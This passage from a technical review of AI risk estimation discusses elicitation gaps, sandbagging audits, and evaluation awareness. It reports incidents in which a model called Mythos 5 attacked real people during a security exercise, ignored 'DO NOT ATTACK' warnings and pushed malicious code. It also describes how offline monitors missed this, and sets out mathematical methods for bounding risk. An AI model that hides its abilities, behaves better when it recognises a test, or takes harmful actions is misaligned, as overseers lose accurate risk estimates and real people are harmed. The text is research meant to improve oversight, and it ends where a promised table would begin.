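A model that succeeds in 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A test that allows only one try therefore understates what the model can do for anyone who can keep trying.

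Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed how much models gained from techniques that people applied after the main training. These included better prompts, web browsers and other tools, programs that let a model work in several steps, and methods for choosing the best of many answers. To compare them, the researchers calculated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. If a benchmark score rises by $b$ points each time training compute doubles, a technique that adds $g$ points is worth a factor of

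$$2^{g/b}.$$

If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a model's test score, a tool that adds 12 points is equivalent to about 5.3 times the compute. "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it reviewed were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A risk estimate can therefore become too low even if the model never changes, because its users may add tools that the testers didn't have.

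In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can recover a deliberately hidden ability. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore full performance without it. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough, and training on one task could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

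Without demonstrations, the researchers could score the model's answers and train it with reinforcement learning. This often worked, but they warned that elicitation may be unreliable without good demonstrations. People may be unable to provide these when a model's hidden ability exceeds their own, which is also when an underestimate would matter most.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but tests can still understate what a model is able to do. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's cyber ranges at a budget of 100 million tokens, so its score depended partly on where the testers set the limit.

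Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) reports that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier evaluations, and that the results did not provide an upper limit.

METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend across earlier models, information from Anthropic and weaknesses it had observed, such as poor choices about which metrics to focus on. That may well be right, but it is a forecast from a trend and could be wrong if the model improved faster than the trend.

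### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test because it hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. A red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

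A blue team then tried to identify the sandbagging models. It had 160 person-hours and a weaker, honest model for comparison, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train, it found the model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

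The researchers examined ten methods in all, some of them only after the game.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, varying the prompts, using different user personas | Failed against models trained to imitate a weaker model's answers |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of deceit in a model's internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagging model, but the honest models' odd habits caused false alarms |
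| Sandbagging probes, fuzzing (adding noise inside the model), sparse autoencoders (which break internal activity into simpler features) | Showed promise, but only once the researchers knew which models were sandbagging |
| Training on correct demonstrations of the test task | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but also improved some honest ones |
| Training on other tasks, training the model not to refuse | Neither removed the sandbagging nor revealed it |

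Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore full performance. This method was an unreliable way to detect whether a model had been hiding its ability, because a higher score after training could also mean that the model had learned something. For a risk estimate, that distinction often doesn't matter. If training raises a model's success rate from 5% to 40%, the developers should use 40% in either case, since someone who obtained the model could train it the same way.

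Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that learn to sandbag on their own. All their tests had clear correct answers, so demonstrations were easy to obtain. Evaluators may not have demonstrations for open-ended work such as planning a long intrusion.

In real evaluations, testers have relied partly on what models write down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning provides weaker evidence as models write down less of it.

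Sandbagging also undermines the simple multiplication of attempts and success, because a model that intends harm has more reason than a harmless one to hide its ability. Let $a$ be the attempt rate and $s$ the success rate, both uncertain. The expected risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \text{Cov}(a,s),$$

and the last term, the covariance, is positive if the models most likely to try are also the most capable.

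Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a harmful disposition. If it does, it attempts harm in 10% of tasks and secretly succeeds in half of those attempts. If it doesn't, it never tries, and would succeed only 0.1% of the time if it did. The average attempt rate is 1% and the average success rate is about 5.1%, which multiply to a risk of about 1 in 2,000. The correct figure is 10% × 10% × 50%, or 1 in 200, so the developers would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten even though both averages were right.

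### When a model recognises the test

Training a model on demonstrations helps to measure what it can do. Its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

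Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but when asked, both could tell test scenarios from real use. The researchers then built a simulation of a company's internal coding agent, and none of the models could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real ones. Realistic tests are therefore possible, at least for some kinds of work and for models of that generation.

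The effect on a measured propensity is easy to calculate. Let $v$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $a_1$ its attempt rate in those runs and $a_0$ its attempt rate in the others. The test will show a rate of

$$a_{\text{test}} = v\,a_1 + (1-v)\,a_0.$$

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its true rate of misbehaviour there is $a_0$. Suppose $a_0$ is 10% and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If a successor with the same disposition recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. The successor would look about ten times safer, even though its true rate is still 10%.

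Tests can also overstate how often a model will attack in real use. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in attacking. If it believes this in half of its test runs, and attacks in 30% of those runs and 2% of the others, the measured attack rate will be 16%, eight times the rate to expect in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both kinds of belief. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated, so its attempt rate of 32% may be higher than its rate on a real network. But they don't regard such statements as an excuse, because Mythos 5 also called real people simulated in the July incident. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real.

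Evaluators need to observe how a model behaves, because its answers about its conduct may not match what it does. As described earlier, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. In simulated replays of the July incident, it attacked in every run even after the researchers added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A risk estimate based on its answers would have been far too low.

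### Better training or better recognition?

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 made far fewer attempts, and there are two competing explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. (Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.)

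In AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, whereas the newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness of being tested. They therefore couldn't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. The level of awareness found also depends on how it is measured. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment.

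Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in its study of the four earlier incidents at another testing partner. It recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, had generally declined across its released models.

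Anthropic tested a possible cause by adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning. This reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and Anthropic suggests the exercises may account for some of the improvement. The experiment is more direct evidence for the training explanation than a comparison of released models, which differ in many ways. But it measured reasoning, not attacks, and Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

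In AISI's test, Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. If Opus 5 had the same disposition as Mythos 5 but never attacked when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise about 98% of the tests to produce this result. If it recognised 80% and attacked in none of those, its attack rate in the remaining runs would be 5%, still far below that of Mythos 5. Even if recognition explains only part of the difference, it could easily make the remaining risk look several times smaller than it is. These estimates hold only if the runs in which Opus 5 suspected nothing were otherwise typical.

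The two organisations also got very different results for the same models. Opus 5 took the harmful action in 1% of runs in AISI's test and about 30% in Anthropic's, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and about 30%. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the figures needn't match. AISI's rates could be too low because the newer models often suspected that its scenarios were alignment tests. Anthropic's could be too high because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Neither organisation's figures can safely be used as the attempt rate in a risk estimate for real use.

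### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines such evidence. It covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Anthropic had rated the risk very low in February, and said in August that the evidence could still support that rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had also rated the risk very low, "but not fully negligible".

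Anthropic's argument covers both whether its models would attempt serious harm and whether they would succeed. On success, it thinks the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. On attempts, it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about and thinks it very unlikely that a severe, general form has gone unnoticed. It bases this last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

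Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify more confidence than any one of them, if they don't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness might be one such reason, because it could distort tests of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes or change suddenly as they grow.

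In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

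Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic's own incident study supports the doubt about detection. The company acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Its new offline monitors, which check a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. However, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in all the main incidents, so the safeguards may contribute more than METR's judgement suggests.

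If METR is right about why the risk was low, the estimate applies only to models with similar abilities. A more capable model with the same disposition and safeguards would be more dangerous, and methods that might miss the higher risk could still give the old estimate. The report's coverage ended before Anthropic released Opus 5.

METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's risk reports, on whether models could automate research, suggest that such an estimate may not hold for long. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of this kind, although it found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. By November, METR agreed that the July models' catastrophic risk had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early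 warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

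## Methods for keeping risk estimates accurate, and what each assumes

A risk estimate may stop being valid with the next model. To account for this, developers can collect data on the new agent, add a margin for error, or keep the agent's behaviour close to what they have already measured. Several of these methods come with proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions, most of which become harder to meet as agents grow more capable.

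### Relabelling on the current policy

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with new states by collecting labels for them. They designed it for imitation learning, in which a network learns to act like an expert. For example, a network trained only on an expert's driving doesn't learn how to get back from the edge of the road, because the expert never goes there.

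1. Run the current network and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the network.

Suppose the network makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its training states, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. After ordinary imitation, the extra penalty over $T$ steps can be as high as $\epsilon T^2$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more follow. DAgger also trains the network on states it reaches itself, and after enough rounds the best network's extra penalty is at most about $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to later penalties. Over 1,000 steps, with an error rate of 0.1% and a $u$ of 5, the extra penalty is at most about 5 instead of 1,000.

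The same loop works for a risk estimator if the expert labels each action as harmful or harmless. Chatbot developers do something similar when they retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the latest model's answers.

Malik and colleagues add a recalibration step. After each round, they train the network on one part of the data and use the rest to fit a correction to its probabilities. They tested the correction on probabilities of rewards and movements, but not of harm. In tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses between options to earn a reward, the total reward over 2,000 choices rose from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest cover data, out of a possible 1,200. It barely changed on two artificial data sets that already fitted the agent's assumptions. On a simulated running robot, the recalibrated system needed half as much experience as the leading method.

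Relabelling assumes someone can label the new policy's actions correctly. As the agent grows more capable, harmful examples become rarer and take more work to collect, and the overseer may not recognise them. The new policy must also run before anyone can label what it does, so its first actions are still judged by the outdated estimate. Developers can run it in a sandbox first, but a model that can detect the sandbox may behave differently there.

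### Online recalibration

A forecaster can also correct itself from outcomes, without a model of the agent. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary picks to make it fail.

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the adversary can make its forecasts miscalibrated by causing harm whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore chooses its number partly at random. The adversary may know the probability of each number but must act before learning which one was chosen.

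A simple version uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each, equal to the harms that occurred minus the harms expected. Suppose forecasts of 20% have led to three more harms than expected, and forecasts of 30% to one fewer. The forecaster now picks 20% with probability 1/4 and 30% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of their tallies. If harm follows, a forecast of 30% moves its tally closer to zero and a forecast of 20% moves its tally further away. If no harm follows, the reverse happens. Either way, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel, so the adversary can't drive the tallies far from zero. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, or a number with a tally of zero, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low. In the long run, the observed frequencies come within about one grid step of the forecasts, and a finer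 grid brings them closer.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, but it has two limits. First, a calibrated forecast may be uninformative. Suppose a weaker agent causes harm in 1% of its first 1,000 actions, and its stronger successor does so in 4% of the next 1,000. A constant forecast of 2.5% is calibrated over the whole sequence, yet it is 2.5 times the weaker agent's actual rate and well below the stronger agent's.

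The forecaster also needs to learn whether each action caused harm. If a monitor misses some of the harm, the forecasts will match the recorded harm but underestimate the actual harm. The forecaster can't learn from a series of outcomes when the harm is irreversible, because the forecast would be corrected only after the catastrophe had happened.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods turn the scores of any estimator, however badly calibrated, into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose an estimator has scored 99 past harmful actions. If the next harmful action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the fifth-lowest old score. A rule that blocks every action with at least that score will therefore miss at most 5% of harmful actions on average. With a poor estimator, the rule still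 meets this limit but blocks more harmless actions.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the old and new cases would not change the probability of the data. A new policy breaks this assumption. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) repaired the method for covariate shift by weighting each case by its density ratio $w(x)$. The new case then has the share

$$\frac{w(x_{\text{new}})}{w(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

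To keep the miss rate at 5%, the new case's share of the total weight plus the shares of all old cases below the threshold must total at most 5%. With 99 old cases and equal weights, the threshold is again the fifth-lowest score. But if the new policy takes this kind of action 17.6 times as often as the old one, and the old cases' weights average 1, the new case has a share of 15%. This exceeds the 5% limit, so no threshold meets the target and the rule must block the action. With correct weights, the method becomes more cautious as the policies diverge. If developers have to estimate the weights and underestimate them, they lose the guarantee.

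Another difficulty is that the model's own choices can cause the shift. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) studied this in protein design, where a model trained on proteins already tested picks the next one to test. The new protein therefore depends on the earlier ones. They called this feedback covariate shift and adjusted the weights to account for it. Their result applies to a policy that developers have already fixed. If developers instead compare several policies and pick the most ambitious one that looks safe, they select for risk estimates that are too low.

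### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make that choice part of the calibration. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is known to be within a tolerance $\alpha$, and an untested policy $\pi$. They limit how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one does:

$$\pi_b(a \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi(a \mid x),\ b\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}.$$

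A very small cap $b$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The method starts with a small cap and raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the risk by reweighting the safe policy's data and adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. It stops at the last cap before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$.

The earlier example of three policies can illustrate this method if its routine and unusual cases are treated as actions. The weaker policy, with a risk of 1%, can serve as the safe one, and the stronger policy, with a risk of 4.5%, as the new one. With a tolerance of 2%, the right cap is about 2.1, which reduces the share of unusual actions the agent takes from 40% to 15%. In practice nobody knows the risk of each kind of action, so the method has to estimate the overall risk from the safe policy's record.

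If the loss $L$ lies between 0 and $B$, the deployed policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. If the tolerance is 2%, $B$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is about 3%. For a tolerance of one in 10,000, $\epsilon$ would also have to be about one in 10,000 just to keep the bound at twice the tolerance. Because of the imaginary worst case, the method would need at least 9,999 cases from the safe policy, and more if the policies differed much.

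Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed sequences for a simplified biological design task. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the final designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a separate test on medical answers from GPT-3.5, a related method filtered out doubtful claims. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target while retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

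These tolerances are far too loose for serious harm. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before, and that the distribution of users' requests stays the same. A stronger agent tends to attract harder requests, so the second assumption may fail even if the cap works perfectly.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes two more weaknesses. The proof requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, and nobody had shown how the practical approximation affects the guarantee. The bound also holds only on average, so an unlucky set of calibration data can still lead to a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance.

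One method accounts for the optimizer's curse directly. It simulates how large the worst underestimate of risk, $\ell(\lambda) - \hat{\ell}(\lambda)$, is likely to be among all candidate policies, where $\ell(\lambda)$ is the true risk of policy $\lambda$ and $\hat{\ell}(\lambda)$ is the estimate. It then sets a margin $q$ that the worst underestimate exceeds with a probability of only $\delta$. A policy qualifies if $\hat{\ell}(\lambda) + q \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the risk tolerance. If none qualifies, the system falls back on a policy already known to be safe. As the amount of data grows, the probability of deploying a policy whose true risk exceeds $\alpha$ falls to $\delta$ or less. The proof does not establish this bound for a fixed amount of data, and it assumes a fixed, finite list of candidates.

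In one test, a language model answered safety questions and could decline when unsure. Guo and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate among the answers given and a 20% chance of exceeding it. Their method met this target and had the lowest error rate of the methods they compared. But they fixed the sequence of models in advance, so no model learned from the data collected during the test. Neither team tested a language-model agent that uses tools over many steps.

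### Conformal policy learning

Another way to define harm is by comparison with doing nothing. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider a rule $\hat{\pi}$ that decides who should receive a treatment. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Their theorem is

$$P\big(Y(\hat{\pi}(X)) < Y(0)\big) \le \alpha.$$

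The probability that the rule treats a new person and leaves them worse off than no treatment would have is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any amount of data and any scoring model, however inaccurate, if treatment was assigned at random with known probabilities and the new person comes from the same population.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so the method counts people who might have been harmed. These are treated people with a bad outcome and untreated people with a good one. It then computes

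$$p = \frac{1 + \text{possible harms among people who scored at least as safe}}{1 + \text{number of calibration cases}}$$

and treats the new person only if $p \le \alpha$. With 399 calibration cases and five such possible harms, $p$ is 1.5%, which is low enough for a limit of 2.5%.

Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy belief. They counted a person as harmed if that person kept the belief after the conversation but would otherwise have lost it.

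| Rule | People treated, of 667 | Estimated harm | Ended with low belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27% |
| Method, aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Method, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The method lost little of the benefit, although the harm estimates have a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. A weighted version can correct for a different mix of people but not for a more persuasive chatbot, because that changes the outcome for the same person. Developers would then need a new experiment.

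Estimating harm over several steps requires a further assumption. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty for estimated harm from the agent's reward. To estimate that harm, they must assume how strongly a person's outcomes under two actions are correlated, which they cannot learn from any data. Suppose one action is better by 1 on average, and the outcomes under each action are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The better action leaves 24% of people worse off if the correlation is 0, but only 1.3% if it is 0.9. Both correlations fit the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend checking a range of them.

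### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can also change the policy in small steps and recalibrate the risk estimates after each one. The limit on step size has to cover the total change since the last calibration, because small updates compound. If each update makes an action 1.1 times as likely, 50 updates make it about 117 times as likely.

Language-model developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy $\pi_0$. For reward $R$ and penalty weight $\eta$, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy as

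$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\eta}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\eta}$ times as likely as it was. When $\eta$ is 0.5, the limit is a factor of 7.4, so a harmful output with a probability of one in a million stays below eight in a million. When $\eta$ is 0.05, the factor is 485 million, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

A limit on the divergence alone is weaker than a cap on each action. If harm has a probability $q$ under the base policy and the divergence is at most $K$, its new probability $p$ must satisfy

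$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K.$$

When $q$ is one in a million and $K$ is 1, $p$ can be as high as 9.5%, so a modest divergence over a whole session can allow a rare catastrophe to become common.

Both calculations assume that harm is rare under the base policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference between the model and the people matters. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the model, unsure what they would do in a new situation, gives it a 0.5% chance. An agent that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

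Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem persists for an ideal imitator based on Bayes' rule. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. How far that policy must diverge from the imitator depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and one further number, but not directly on how much human data the imitator has learned from. More data make the simplest new event more complex, but only extremely slowly. A stronger agent is more likely to find such a policy, so a limit on divergence that controls a weak agent may fail for a stronger one.

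They also trained a language model with a KL penalty, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviour a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. The result was bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions that nobody would take. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical version to test.

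### Pessimism and its cost

If developers can't tell how wrong a risk estimate is, they can deliberately raise it. Ju and colleagues use an ensemble of critic networks to predict whether a robot will fall, and average only the highest estimates. If five networks estimate the risk as 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 8%, the ordinary average is 3%, and the average of the two highest is 5.5%. In simulation, the complete system had fewer serious failures than standard training and earned similar rewards.

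Suppose each of five estimates in an ensemble has an even chance of being too low. The highest is too low about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but half the time if they all share the same error. Pessimism based on ensemble disagreement therefore assumes that at least one member's estimate is high enough.

Another method adds to the risk estimate a margin that grows with distance from the training data. This relies on the smoothness assumption described earlier, and distance is again hard to measure for an agent that writes code.

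The drawback is easiest to see with a fixed threshold. In the earlier example of plans, each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Suppose a filter blocks every plan with an estimated risk above 10%, and developers then add two standard deviations to every estimate.

| True risk of the plan | Blocked without the margin | Blocked with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 62% |
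| 50% | 98.6% | 99.999% |

The margin blocks nearly all of the dangerous plans, but also most of the safer ones. It gives less protection against an agent that searches many plans for the one with the lowest risk estimate. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.2 standard deviations too low, which more than cancels the margin.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers rules about a language model's output for which no algorithm can decide every case. It proves that a filter that blocks everything such a rule forbids must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But blocking too much can be dangerous, for example if it stops an agent from repairing a security hole. The conservative critics described earlier face the same trade-off between missing dangerous actions and blocking safe ones. A stronger agent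 makes it worse by spending more time in states where the estimator has little data.

### A bound from cautious hypotheses

An estimator can instead consider several explanations of the world and base its risk estimate on the most worrying one that the data still support. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the most pessimistic member puts the risk of an action at 1%, the true risk is at most 1%. To keep far-fetched theories from blocking every action, the method includes only theories that are plausible enough, and the proof addresses how to do this without excluding the right one.

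Let $P(i \mid Z)$ be the probability of theory $i$ after the observations $Z$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i^* \mid Z,z) = P(i^* \mid Z)\,\frac{P^*(z)}{m(z)},$$

where $P^*(z)$ is the true theory's prediction and $m(z)$ is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their current probabilities. Since $z$ occurs with probability $P^*(z)$, the expected value of $1/P(i^* \mid Z,z)$ is

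$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{P(i^* \mid Z)\,P^*(z)} = \frac{\sum_z m(z)}{P(i^* \mid Z)} \le \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid Z)}.$$

The sum covers the observations the true theory allows, so the $m(z)$ add up to at most 1. The inverse of the true theory's probability therefore never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is its probability before any data.

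Now rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a share $c$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Since that total is at most 1, any theory with a probability of at least $c$ stays in. If developers choose $c$ below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in the set $S$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, and then, for every action $x$,

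$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*) \le \max_{i \in S} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i).$$

The bound requires several conditions.

- The true theory is among the hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero.
- The hypotheses can be numbered, even if the list is infinite.
- The system computes their probabilities exactly.
- Developers know enough about $P(i^*)$ to set $c$ low enough.
- The theories define harm correctly, including harm that sensors fail to record.

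Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. The game exploded if a reward exceeded a certain level. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely combinations of features that might determine the rewards. For a 95% guarantee, $c$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. Over 10,000 games, values of $c$ near zero led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. Values near 1 led to frequent explosions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true risk was 50%. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

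The bound also gives some protection against tampering. A theory that defines harm as real damage and one that defines it as recorded damage make the same predictions until somebody falsifies a record. Until then the data can't rule out either, so for a small enough $c$ both are likely to stay in the set. If tampering counts as harm under the real-damage theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

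Greater capability most threatens the requirement that the hypotheses include the truth, because they must cover whatever a stronger agent might do, including routes nobody has thought of. Any large system would also need a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the approximation, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a network to estimate such probabilities without pursuing goals. The training data separate facts from people's claims, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The system withholds its answer when the predicted harm of answering exceeds that of not answering by too much.

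The theorem in that paper gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the argument is that these patterns are rare and that nothing in training favours them. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An agent searching for the lowest estimate will tend to find such mistakes, and it may need only one, uncoordinated with any others. The paper describes requirements for a system but does not test one.

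### Making the estimator stronger along with the agent

Developers can also rebuild the estimator from each new generation of models. They train the new model as a judge, check its calibration on cases with known outcomes, and use it to oversee the agent. This narrows the gap in ability between the estimator and the agent, but no theorem guarantees that the estimates will be accurate. The method assumes that the estimator can detect harm the agent overlooks or hides.

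An estimator built from the agent's own model may have the same blind spots, and models' mistakes overlap more as the models improve. Suppose an estimator misses 10% of harmful actions in a general test, but 50% of those the agent fails to recognise as harmful. If the agent avoids actions it recognises as harmful, the harmful actions it still takes are mostly ones it fails to recognise, and an estimate based on the 10% figure understates the undetected harm about fivefold. Developers can measure this overlap by planting known faults or by asking the estimator to judge the agent's past mistakes, but both methods cover only faults that somebody has found.

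Deliberate, coordinated underestimation is a separate risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is unlikely, but their argument doesn't cover a judge trained with rewards for its effects on the world, so developers who turn a reward-trained agent into its own judge can't rely on it. Agnihotri and Kapoor's language-model judge stayed calibrated while the policy improved, but it was about fifteen times the size of the model it judged. Developers can't maintain that size advantage when judging the most capable model available.

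The table compares the seven methods. "Tested on" refers to the experiments described in this and earlier sections.

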